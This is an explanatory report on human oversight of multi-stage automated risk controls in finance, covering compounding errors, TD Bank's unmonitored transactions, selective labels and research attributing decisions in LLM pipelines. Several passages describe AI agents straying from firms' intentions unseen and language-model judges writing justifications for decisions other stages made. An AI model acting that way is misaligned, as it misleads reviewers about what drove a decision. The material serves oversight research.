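# Human oversight of multi-stage automated decision systems in financial risk control

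## What are multi-stage risk controls, and where do people fit in?

Banks, payment firms, brokers and exchanges control risk by passing each case through a series of checks. The case may be a payment, a loan application, a new customer or an order to buy shares. The risk may be fraud, money laundering (moving criminal money so that it looks lawful), a borrower who will not repay, or a trade large enough to damage the firm. One system confirms who the customer is, another compares names with a list, another calculates a score, and a person or a further system decides what to do about the result. This series, from first data to final action, is called a decision chain, and each step that takes an input and passes on an output is a stage.

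Firms build chains mainly because of volume. One large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day across its transactions, card and online payments and digital banking, according to a case study in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. No workforce could read that much, so cheap automated checks go first and clear nearly everything, and people review what remains. This makes the chain affordable, but it also means that the early stages determine what the reviewers see.

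### One transfer through the chain

In an invented example, a company that imports furniture opened a bank account four months ago. This morning, six deposits arrived from private individuals who had never paid the company before. This afternoon, someone logged in and ordered a transfer of €48,000 to a new supplier abroad.

The chain began four months earlier, with an identity check. When the company applied for the account, the bank verified its registration and its owners' documents, asked what business it did and rated its risk as "medium". Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. Today a narrower identity check confirms that the login comes from a familiar device and carries the right credentials. Later stages accept both results without rechecking them.

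The next stage is sanctions screening, in which software compares the names of the sender, the recipient and the recipient's bank with official lists of people, firms and governments that the law forbids the bank to deal with. Spellings vary, especially between alphabets, so the software looks for near matches as well as exact ones, and a near match stops the payment until someone checks it. The supplier's name is not close enough to any name on the lists, so the transfer continues.

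A model then calculates a risk score from the amount, the age of the account, the new payee, the morning's deposits and many other details. If the score is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the bank's threshold is 0.75, the transfer becomes an alert, a case that an automated stage has marked for further examination. With a score of 0.74, the money would leave at once, and nobody at the bank would know to examine the transfer.

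Alerts can arrive faster than analysts can review them, and many concern honest customers. The triage stage sorts them into alerts to close, examine or treat as urgent. The €48,000 has not left yet, so this alert is urgent and goes to an analyst. Escalation means passing a case from an automated stage to a person, or from one person to someone more senior.

The analyst checks the account history, the company register, earlier alerts on the same customer and whatever the bank knows about the six depositors, and she may ask the company for an invoice. The six strangers sending money to a furniture importer might be paying for sofas, or they might be victims of a scam whose proceeds the company is moving abroad.

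Her conclusion leads to the disposition, the final outcome of the case. The bank can release the transfer, decline it, or hold it while staff find out more. If the suspicion stands, the bank reports it to the responsible national authority and may restrict the account so that no more money leaves. Many countries forbid banks to tell customers about these reports, so a wrongly suspected company may lose the use of its account without being told why.

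Some banks would not have caught this transfer in time. Sanctions and fraud checks usually run before a payment leaves, but monitoring for money laundering often runs afterwards, sometimes overnight. An analyst who reviews the €48,000 transfer the next morning can still report it and restrict the account, but she can no longer stop the payment.

### Cards, loans and trades

A card payment goes through a similar chain while the shopper waits at the till. Software authenticates the card, scores the purchase and approves or declines it before any employee could open the case. The person who examines the alert is often the cardholder, who gets a message asking whether the purchase was genuine. The bank with the 80 million daily signals sends its customers thousands of fraud warnings a day through its app.

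Lending leaves more room for human review, since business loans can take days or weeks. A lender checks identity, collects records of income and debt, calculates a credit score and then either decides automatically or refers the application to an underwriter, the employee who judges the risk. Controls continue after the loan is paid out. In another of the Financial Stability Board's case studies, a regional bank uses a model to watch small businesses for early signs of weakening cash flow. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. This gave staff time to talk to the borrowers and reschedule debts. The case study does not give the number of healthy borrowers the model also flagged, so readers cannot judge how much staff time the alerts took.

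A medium-sized commercial bank built an assistant that extracts data from a small business's financial documents and drafts the credit proposal that a human approver reads. Drafting used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The assistant extracted the data with "over 80%" accuracy, so nearly a fifth of it could be wrong, and the approver has to notice the errors in the finished proposal.

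Risk controls at trading firms are among the fastest. Before an order reaches the exchange, automated checks take a small fraction of a second to compare its size, its price and the firm's total exposure with limits that people set in advance. People watch the results afterwards, but they don't read individual orders as they pass through the checks.

### From rules to models to agents

The oldest automated stages follow fixed rules, such as "mark every transfer above €10,000 to a payee less than a week old". Staff can read a rule like this and explain why it caught a given payment, but a criminal who works it out can avoid it by sending €9,900. These rules also catch many honest people, because many ordinary payments meet the same simple conditions as criminal ones.

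Firms added statistical models alongside the rules. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) explains that developers give a model past transactions or applications with their known outcomes, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. The simplest models, such as logistic regression, weigh each factor and add up the results. The most complex are neural networks that work directly from raw sequences of transactions. A model can detect combinations of factors that no employee wrote into a rule, and financial authorities have noted fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases where firms use AI to detect financial crime. However, staff no longer have a readable condition to explain an alert. The analyst reviewing the furniture importer's alert sees a score of 0.83, and the more complex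 the model, the harder it is for her to say why.

The newest addition is the AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps with tools, without a person approving each step. *The Next Wave Arrives*, FinRegLab's market scan of AI agents in finance, describes them as able to "make and execute decisions without ongoing human engagement".

Suppose an agent investigates the €48,000 transfer. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, whereas the agent chooses which records to open, in what order, and when to stop. It then writes a summary and recommends a disposition, or carries one out if the bank has allowed that. The analyst, if one still takes part, reads the summary. If the agent never looked up the six depositors, she can't learn this from a fluent account of the supplier's trading history. She would have to check a log of the agent's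 steps or repeat the search herself. Using an agent for triage changes the analyst's role more. If the agent has permission to close alerts, a person may never see the ones it closes, whereas an analyst doing the same sorting would at least have glanced at each.

Agents are also less stable than the stages they replace. A bank can run a fixed model on last year's cases and expect much the same behaviour next month. The actions and capabilities of agents can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to the Board's final guidance, quoted by PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The June draft had suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board removed that line in October, as CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and instead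 told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager's knowledge of the mistakes junior analysts tend to make may therefore not carry over to agents.

Some medium and large institutions report that generative AI tools that gather information from several sources and draft the investigator's narrative save significant time and make reports more consistent. These are the firms' own accounts, and they describe tools that draft for an investigator, not agents that close cases.

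At the bank with the 80 million signals, an agent continuously looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules to intercept them. The fraud analytics team approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Between the first half of the bank's 2025 financial year and the first half of 2026, losses from fraud fell by more than a fifth. The agent contributed to this fall, though the case study does not separate its effect from that of other changes. Rules, the oldest kind of stage, are still in use here, but an agent now helps to draft them. The team approves the rules but never sees most of the payments they act on.

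### How far adoption has gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were using agents somewhere in the business. This included 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had reached one of the survey's two more mature stages, "scaling" or "transforming". Younger technology-based firms ("fintechs") were more likely than traditional institutions to be running pilots (33% against 24%), but only slightly more likely to have deployed agents (25% against 23%).

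Those numbers cover every function, from software development to customer service. For risk control the survey counted AI of any kind, older statistical models included:

| Use of AI | Full deployment | Pilot or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Money-laundering and identity checks | 24% | 28% |
| Payments monitoring | 22% | 25% |

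Neither set of figures measures how many firms have given alert triage or investigation to an agent, so 52% is not the share of banks with agents in their fraud departments. The sample may also bias the figures in either direction. Firms volunteered and described their own progress, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, which would push the figures up. But 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and these reported less use of agents than larger firms (47% against 57%), so a sample with more big banks might have shown more use.

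About 55% of the same firms count the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI in finance.

### Where a person can stand in the chain

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft of its non-binding guidance lists six common forms of human oversight, which differ in what the person does and when.

- Human in the loop: a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The draft's example is the approval of a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed.
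- AI in the loop: AI supports the people who do the monitoring, and they stay in control. Staff might respond, for instance, when an automated monitor raises an alert that a fraud model's accuracy has slipped.
- Human on the loop: the system acts, and a person monitors it and can intervene. A bank's chatbot handles routine questions and brings in an employee when a customer's messages show frustration.
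- Human in command: people set the system's scope, limits and degree of autonomy and leave single decisions to it. The Board has highly autonomous systems such as agents in mind. A bank might let an agent close alerts on transfers below €1,000 and no others.
- Kill switch: a mechanism that halts or restricts the system at once, as when a firm disables its trading algorithms. It can also work by degrees, with the system handing tasks back to people.
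- Contestability: the customer can appeal. Someone whom an AI-assisted lender has refused, and who suspects bias, asks for a review.

A single chain can combine several of these kinds of oversight, and the label depends on which decision is being described. The bank whose agent drafts fraud rules has a human in the loop for every rule, but for the millions of payments those rules then sort, its staff are closer to being in command. Both descriptions are true, but a firm that reports only the first makes its staff seem to check more than they do.

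The forms of oversight also differ in what harm they can still prevent. If a person must approve the furniture importer's transfer, the €48,000 stays in the account until she does. A kill switch prevents the next bad transfer but can't reverse one that has already been sent. An appeal begins after the decision has affected the customer.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Placing a person in the chain is not enough to make oversight effective. The Board lists the assumption "that human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that weaken it. According to the draft, oversight is meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The opposite is oversight done only to satisfy a formal requirement.

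For the analyst with the €48,000 alert, ability means that she can see the evidence behind the score and knows what the model does badly. Authority means that she can hold the payment without first persuading the manager who handles the importer's account. Incentive is easier to overlook and depends on how the bank rates her. If it counts alerts closed per hour, spending half an hour carefully checking one transfer hurts her rating, so the Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Pressure to close alerts quickly contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.

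Time should be a fourth condition alongside the Board's three. It should be separate from ability because a reviewer with the necessary skill and authority may still open the case after the money has left. Oversight is therefore meaningful when the people doing it have the ability, authority, incentive and time to change the outcome.

Human oversight can fail because people cannot trace how the system reached a conclusion. An analyst reads that the deposits are "consistent with retail sales" and approves the conclusion without knowing whether a model inferred it, an agent checked it, or someone typed it into a form four months ago. Oversight can also fail because people cannot act in time, as when the analyst understands the case but opens it the morning after the transfer went through. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recognised both dangers in AI agents, which, as TechCentral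 reported in *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene quickly.

The obvious remedies conflict with each other. To trace a conclusion back through every stage, an analyst needs more information and more time to read it. But when a customer expects a payment to arrive within seconds, the analyst does not have half an hour to review it and usually cannot ask for more time.

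## What happens to errors as stages are added?

A bank reports or stops a criminal transfer only if screening flags it, triage keeps it, and an investigator recognises it. If one stage wrongly clears the transfer, later stages cannot correct the mistake because they never receive the case. One correct decision at any stage is also enough to clear an honest customer. Adding a filtering stage therefore tends to spare more honest customers and miss more criminals.

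### Multiplying through the chain

A stage's recall is the share of truly bad cases that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly marks as bad. The overall recall of a three-stage chain is a product:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is the stage's recall on the bad cases that reach it. For triage, r is the share it keeps of the criminal transfers that screening marked, not the share it would keep if it saw every criminal transfer.

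A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are criminal. Screening flags 90% of the criminal transfers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Triage keeps 80% of the alerts on criminal transfers and 10% of the alerts on honest ones. Investigators recognise 85% of the criminal cases they receive.

| Stage | Criminal transfers caught | Honest transfers still marked | Criminal transfers missed here |
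|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 900 | 49,950 | 100 |
| Triage | 720 | 4,995 | 180 |
| Investigation | 612 | not specified | 108 |

Overall recall is 61.2%, although every stage has a recall of at least 80%. Of the 388 misses, 280 occur before a person reviews the case. Better training for investigators cannot recover those 280, so the chain would catch only 720 of the 1,000 cases even if investigators never made a mistake.

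Triage loses the most criminal transfers of any stage, but without it investigators would receive 50,850 alerts, fewer than 2% of them criminal, instead of 5,715, of which about one in eight is criminal. At half an hour per case, their work would rise from roughly 2,900 hours to 25,400. If they still identified 85% of the criminal transfers they reviewed, which is doubtful at that volume, they would find 765, or 153 more than with triage. The bank has to decide whether finding those 153 justifies more than 22,000 extra hours, which it can't do from triage's 80% recall alone.

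More bad cases are lost as stages are added. If each stage flags 95% of the bad cases that reach it and passes only those on, five stages catch 77% of all bad cases and ten catch 60%.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

This multiplication is exact because each rate in the example describes the cases that reach that stage. Firms often have standalone rates instead, which a vendor or validation team obtains by running one stage by itself on known bad cases. A firm can multiply standalone rates only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one stage doesn't change the probability of a miss by another.

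There is good reason to doubt that errors at different stages are independent in a bank. The score for the furniture importer and the rule that sorts its alert may both use the "medium" risk rating from four months ago, so an error in that rating would make both stages wrong.

Suppose the invented bank buys a second screening tool as a backup, and a transfer becomes an alert if either tool marks it. Each tool alone catches 90% of the 1,000 criminal transfers. If their errors were independent, the second tool would catch 90 of the 100 that the first one missed, and 10 would get through. But those 100 are probably not a random sample. They may come from old accounts and involve ordinary amounts, so that both tools give them low scores. If the second tool catches only 40 of them, 60 get through, six times as many as the bank expected, and the bank's overall recall rises only from 90% to 94%.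 The second tool could still have 90% recall on its own, because it could also catch 860 of the 900 transfers that the first tool found.

Shared errors cause a different problem when both stages must flag a case before it reaches investigators. The criminal transfers that screening flags are then the obvious ones, and triage keeps more of them than its standalone rate would suggest. But triage is meant to remove false alarms, and if it relies on the same signals as screening, the same honest customers look suspicious at both stages. If triage kept 40% of the honest alerts instead of 10%, investigators would receive 20,700 cases, of which the same 720 would be criminal.

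Checks at separate banks can share errors too. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that many institutions pool data on suspected fraud and buy scores from a few vendors. One faulty update could make many banks wrongly decline the same customers at once. They illustrate this with a simulation of two trading firms that follow a common signal. The chance that both lose money rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress.

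These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. They concern simulated trading losses, and Aldridge and Krawciw chose the model's parameters to reproduce them. Each firm's chance of a loss also rises in the model, from 60% to 85%. Two independent firms, each with an 85% chance of a loss, would both lose 72% of the time, so the common signal accounts for only about seven percentage points of the 79.3%.

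### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

A stage has zero recall for transactions it never receives, so the product of all the stages' recalls for those transactions is also zero. For years, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had money-laundering controls that never received some of its transactions. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the laws on monitoring and reporting. The bank and its US parent company agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

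The chain had an ordinary design in which fixed rules, which the bank called scenarios, produced alerts, and analysts could file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. But according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), which sets out the charges, the software monitored only about 8% of the bank's transaction volume. It left out most cheques, many other transaction types and all domestic automated clearing house (ACH) transfers, the electronic payments that carry most American wages and household bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion passed through the bank without automated monitoring. The bank did not substantively update the system from at least 2014 to 2022, and the Justice Department says the exclusions were intentional.

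FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, gives a longer history in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of this account. The bank installed the software in 2008 with some of the vendor's standard scenarios and did not consider whether they suited its products. By 2012, staff knew that the software monitored almost no domestic ACH transfers. They proposed a scenario to cover these transfers, but a senior manager rejected it.

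In 2017 an internal assessment recorded that no such monitoring was active. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH transfers as covered. The software monitored only a small international portion of them, and nobody tested which types of transaction it was receiving. One executive had heard by 2017 that investigators did not typically monitor cheques, and in 2019 became responsible for the bank's compliance with the main US money-laundering law.

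In the summer of 2023, a consultant working on a bank's replacement transaction monitoring system warned that it would produce far more alerts, partly because it would cover cheques and more wire transfers. A senior manager wrote that August, "WOW, there is a significant difference". Over the next six months, executives received at least four presentations comparing the two systems. According to one presentation, the new system would monitor an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. The bank estimated it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts. It began to reduce the risk only after a regulator became aware of the gap.

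The two authorities differ slightly on what senior leaders knew. The Justice Department states that senior executives and members of the US parent's audit committee knew at various times of "long-term, pervasive, and systemic deficiencies" in the controls. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone had raised the monitoring problems with executive management or the boards until late in the period. Both can be true if the leaders knew the controls were weak but did not know that most transactions never went through them.

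The analysts reviewing alerts could not have discovered the gap from their own queue. They had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and nothing in that backlog showed that other transactions were missing. The rules were simple and employees pointed out what they missed, but executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm" under which budgets were not supposed to grow. The case is strong evidence of how much an early stage can hide from later reviewers, but because complicated technology did not cause the failure, it is weak evidence about AI models.

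Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Complete monitoring might not have caught all of it. Much of the money arrived as cash over the counter, where branch employees could see it and report it by a separate route.

### What a score or summary leaves out

Each stage usually passes on less information than it received. A score of 0.83 might reflect a new payee and a recently opened account, or six deposits from strangers. If the triage stage receives only the score, it cannot treat the two cases differently, however good its model is.

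One wrong field can disable a later stage in the same way. In July 2023, TD Bank discovered that its records listed some international wires as domestic. In the previous month, 7.31% of outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field instead of the real destination. Staff thought the error might be ten years old. The scenarios for high-risk countries relied on that field, so they missed these wires even though they worked as designed.

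People also lose information when they pass a case on. In May 2020, TD Bank branch employees reported that two people were "working together" to deposit cash at several branches and machines. Both belonged to a network run by Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to coordinating a large laundering scheme. The investigators' report to the Treasury did not clearly explain the collusion or name both people as subjects. According to FinCEN, this deprived law enforcement of a chance to identify the network sooner. A manager then told the branch to stop sending reports on the two for six months because an investigation was already open. After this and similar instructions, some branch employees assumed that the bank's money-laundering specialists had judged the activity acceptable.

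An early error by an AI agent can also shape the work that follows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents struggle with long plans that are hard to check, because early errors compound over every later step. Their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, is not specific to finance. Suppose an agent investigating the furniture importer mistakes the six depositors for customers. It then has no reason to search for them, so it looks up the price of sofas and finds that the amounts fit. A second agent reads the resulting summary and rates the case as low risk. Each step after the first is reasonable given what came before, but the mistake appears better supported in the final summary than it did at the start.

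### Moving one threshold

A stage's threshold also sets the workload of the next stage. Suppose the invented bank makes screening more sensitive, so that it marks 95% of criminal transfers and 10% of honest ones. Nobody adjusts triage, which now passes on 760 criminal cases and 9,990 honest ones, or 10,750 in total. The investigators still have time for only 5,715. If they pick cases at random and never reach the rest, they open about 404 of the criminal ones and recognise about 343. Overall recall falls from 61.2% to 34%, although screening catches more criminal transfers and no other stage has become less accurate.

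More investigators or a stricter triage threshold would prevent this, but the team that changes the screening has to warn the others first. TD Bank had a similar problem at a later stage. As it worked through its overdue alerts, it found more customers to remove, and requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about that summer, one person reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers the bank had already decided to remove received more than $5 billion in accounts it had not yet closed.

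An old threshold can also be wrong for a new product. TD Bank launched Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, in 2017. Three years later it added these payments to monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which required roughly $10,000 to move within five business days to trigger an alert. Zelle customers could send at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, although the service carried over $75 billion between 2017 and 2023.

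Managers were reluctant to correct such settings because doing so would create work. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries, senior managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. Staff could remove countries from the list but could not add any.

A firm that resets a threshold to keep its workload constant may still change which customers are flagged. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, relied partly on a proxy for a legally protected characteristic. They reset its threshold so that it still declined about 12.5% of transactions. The rate of wrongful declines rose from 11% to 25% among honest customers in the affected group and fell to 5% among other honest customers. Neither the total decline rate nor fraud losses changed enough to trigger an alarm. Because the customers are synthetic, the simulation shows that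 steady totals can hide such a shift, but not how often this happens at real banks.

### Learning only from investigated cases

A bank finds out whether a transfer was criminal mainly by investigating it. In the million-transfer example, investigators examine 5,715 cases and reach a verdict on each. The 280 criminal transfers among the other 994,285 get no verdict and look like ordinary payments in the bank's records. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

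It matters most when the bank trains its next model. If developers label every transfer without a verdict as honest, the training data will contain 280 mislabelled criminal transfers, plus the 108 that investigators wrongly cleared. Training on these labels pushes the new model to pass similar transfers, including the kinds that the old model missed.

Errors are easier to discover for some risks than for others. A cardholder who notices a fraudulent purchase will usually complain, so the bank gets a label within weeks even if every stage missed the fraud. Money laundering rarely produces a customer complaint, and a missed transfer may stay unlabelled until the police ask about it. In lending, the refused applications are the ones that stay unlabelled, because lenders never learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

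Missing labels also make a chain look better than it is. Many banks track a conversion rate, the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report. In the example, if investigators report only the 612 criminal transfers they recognise, the rate is 10.7%. Suppose the bank makes triage stricter, so that it keeps 60% of the criminal alerts and 2% of the honest ones. Investigators then receive 1,539 cases and recognise 459 criminal transfers. The conversion rate nearly triples to 30% and the workload falls by almost three quarters, so a manager would probably call the change a success. Overall recall has dropped from 61.2% to 45.9%, but the manager cannot see this because the bank doesn't know there were 1,000 criminal transfers to find.

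FinCEN found that in earlier years TD Bank tuned its scenarios mainly by looking at conversion rates and trying to reduce false positives. A 2017 review recommended that the bank also pay attention to "capturing true positives".

In 2011, managers at the bank paused a scenario that looked for large cash deposits into business accounts. They meant the pause to be temporary, but it lasted at least a decade and caused the bank to miss more than 150 alerts on a group of companies that claimed to trade in precious metals. A scenario that is off produces no alerts, so investigators confirm no cases that would be evidence the bank needs it. Reviewing a random sample of the transfers that the automated stages cleared would supply some of the missing evidence.

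### Can every part pass its audit while the chain fails?

In the million-transfer example, screening, triage and investigation could each meet the target the bank set for it, even though together they miss 388 of every 1,000 criminal transfers. An auditor who examined each stage separately would then find all three satisfactory.

Aldridge and Krawciw make a broader version of this argument. They describe a fraud pipeline in which separate vendors supply the identity check, the device check and perhaps the scoring model. They argue that each part can meet its specification while the whole pipeline wrongly declines a customer, misses a fraud ring or processes a payment for someone under sanctions, because the fault can lie in what passes between the parts. In their hypothetical case, a bank approves an AI tool that summarises alerts and should receive only a transaction number and a risk score.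 Someone later extends the connection to include the full transaction record. A customer has typed an account number into the memo field, so the bank is now sending that number to an outside company's model. Both systems still work as specified, so an audit of either one finds nothing wrong.

This argument rests on analysis, not on data from a working fraud pipeline. Its closest real evidence comes from a trading strategy that uses an outside language model to turn news articles into numbers. The strategy's ratio of return to risk ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 depending on the model used. A firm's results can evidently depend heavily on a component it does not control, but the strategy is not an example of approved parts combining into a failure.

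An auditor who looked at what the summarising tool actually received would have found the account number, so the failure in the hypothetical case could be blamed on a bad audit. Aldridge and Krawciw partly accept this objection, since their remedies include a written list of the data that each outside tool must not receive. The objection is weaker for the million-transfer example, because however carefully an auditor examines triage, they cannot work out from its 80% recall how much the whole chain catches or which errors triage shares with screening. Someone has to send known bad cases in at the start and count how many come out at the end, and Aldridge and Krawciw recommend tests of this kind. They also want one named person to be responsible for the whole pipeline, in addition to the people who manage each vendor.

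TD Bank is only a partial example of a system that fails even though each stage has passed its own checks. The Justice Department noted that elements of its programme "appeared adequate on paper", and FinCEN found that internal audits of the bank's risk assessments checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly. However, regulators, consultants and the bank's own auditors repeatedly criticised the transaction monitoring over more than a decade, so not every stage had passed. Nobody yet knows how often a system fails when all its stages are sound. An end-to-end test can reveal such a failure, but finding the stage responsible takes further work.

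## Can a reviewer tell which stage made the decision?

Suppose the bank held the furniture importer's €48,000, the company complained, and a senior reviewer has to find out what caused the hold. The case file contains the score of 0.83, a note that a rule on new payees also fired, and a summary in which an agent argued that the deposits look like the proceeds of a scam. Any of the three could have caused the hold. If it was the rule, the bank has to defend or change it, and retraining the model would not help the next customer.

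### Logs, explanations and causes

A log records what happened and when, for example, that the model returned 0.83 at 14:02 and the agent opened the company register a minute later. An explanation gives reasons for a result, such as the factors that raised the score most or a paragraph about the deposits. Evidence of cause must show whether the bank would still have held the transfer if one stage had produced a different output.

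A reviewer can easily mistake the first two for the third. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes explaining an agent's decision as tracing the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to it. Such a trace is a detailed log, which can show that the agent read the register before it wrote its summary, but not that anything in the register affected the hold. The draft also warns that explanation methods rest on assumptions, and sometimes on further models, and advises firms to combine several. Combining methods helps when one of them misdescribes a model, but not when the model had no influence on the outcome.

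A language model can write a plausible justification for a decision that another stage made, because it needs only the evidence and the result. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two published systems. In one of them, OCR-APT, which looks for cyberattacks in records of computer activity, one model selects suspicious clusters of events and a language model writes an attack report on each. The researchers gave the language model 26 clusters, 18 of them harmless, and it reported an attack in all 26. It still called all of them malicious when the researchers removed the alert wording and asked for an explicit verdict, so the only real decision was the earlier model's selection.

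The other system, RiskTagger, has a language model grade how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is. The released code assigns the same label for every grade of suspicion and drops the address without a label if the model answers "no suspicion". When the researchers reran identical inputs, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. They used a small model in place of the ones the designers had chosen. A better model might have told OCR-APT's harmless clusters apart, but it would not change RiskTagger's labelling rule.

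A lender with a chain like this could give a refused applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal.

### A pipeline for illicit Bitcoin transactions

The same researchers audited a third pipeline in much more depth. It runs on Elliptic++, a public collection of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions, some of which carry a label of licit or illicit. The features that describe each transaction are anonymous, so neither a person nor a language model can read what they mean. A case passes through these stages:

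1. One model scores the transaction, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
2. An investigator agent gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours, with a limited number of tool calls.
3. A compliance agent retrieves relevant clauses from six regulatory documents.
4. A language model, which the researchers call the judge, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction score, then gives a verdict and a justification.
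5. A gate checks whether the cited clauses support the verdict, and downgrades a flag if they do not.
6. A fixed rule flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge concluded.

Escalation to a suspicious activity report also requires a transaction score of at least 0.70. An analyst who receives a flagged case sees a justification that cites regulations, and would naturally assume that the stage that wrote it made the decision.

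### Switching stages off and rerunning

In their method, decision-source attribution, the researchers first name the outcome to be explained, such as "flagged". For each component, they choose in advance a neutral output that the rest of the pipeline can still process. When set to neutral, a judge abstains, a gate lets everything through, and a rule never fires. They then rerun the case with one component set to neutral and the others unchanged. If the outcome changes, that component was a cause of the decision.

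This simple test fails if the judge and the rule would each have flagged the transaction alone. Switching off either one doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to be a cause. The researchers therefore find the smallest number of other components, k, that they must change before the one in question makes a difference. That component's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). It is 1 for a component that made the difference by itself, and 1/2 for each of two components that would each have been enough alone.

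A language model may also answer differently on each run, and components interact. The researchers therefore measure each component's influence with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They run the pipeline many times with each combination of components switched on and record how often it flags the case. A component's credit is the amount it adds to that frequency, averaged over every possible order of switching the components on.

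Take an invented transaction on which the wallet rule always fires and the judge flags in two runs out of five. With both switched off, the probability of a flag is 0. With only the judge it is 0.4, and with the rule, alone or alongside the judge, it is 1. Writing v for these probabilities:

credit of the rule = ½ × [v(rule) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(judge)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8

The judge receives the other 0.2. Credit can also be negative. If a judge always flags a transaction and a gate always cancels the flag, the judge's credit is +½ and the gate's is −½, which add up to the correct total of zero.

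Engineers more often remove a component and measure how far accuracy falls, a test called ablation. The result is an average over many cases, so the importer's reviewer cannot use it to determine what happened in her case.

A stage's responsibility in a single case can differ from its Shapley credit. In one variant of the pipeline, the wallet rule could also clear a flag when every linked wallet had a low score. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already rejected every flag, so the clearing rule changed nothing and had zero responsibility. Its Shapley credit was −1/6, because it would have cleared the flags if the gate had been off. Someone answering a customer's complaint needs the responsibility figure, while Shapley credit is more useful to a team deciding which stage to redesign.

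### The rule decided and the judge explained

The researchers applied the method to 120 cases. Eighty were licit transactions, half with high scores and half with low ones. The other 40 were harder cases linked to wallets with an illicit label, but only 8 of those transactions were themselves illicit. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On average the pipeline flagged a case with a probability of 0.587, and the credit for those flags divided as follows:

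| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 wallet-linked cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The wallet rule accounted for about 94% of the total credit. The judge received credit only on licit transactions, so every flag it contributed was a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of them. The rule's share is still about 90% among the 80 licit transactions alone, so the choice of wallet-linked cases does not explain why it is so large.

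A stage's credit measures how much it influenced a decision, not whether the decision was correct. The rule fired on only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions, and most of its credit on the wallet-linked cases came from flagging licit ones. The researchers also ran the pipeline on later transactions with no close links to the wallet model's training data. The rule produced all of the flags there, on 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 licit ones. The difference between those rates could be due to chance.

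Which stage made the decision also depends on whether the reviewer means the flag or the suspicious activity report. The wallet rule mostly determined whether the pipeline flagged a transaction, but the report also depended on the 0.70 threshold.

### What the judge based its verdicts on

The researchers tested the judge without the gate or the rule to find out whether it used the evidence. They assembled 76 sets of evidence and showed the judge each one twice, with a score of 0.10 and then 0.90. Under the pipeline's own prompt, the small Llama model's verdict followed the score on nearly every set.

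In 28 of the sets, the evidence was readable and consisted of written cases in matched pairs. The cases in each pair differed only in the facts that made one a violation and the other compliant. When the researchers attached a low score to a violation or a high score to a compliant case, the small judge followed the wrong score in 96% of its answers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so in 16%, and Qwen2.5 14B, another open model, in 42%.

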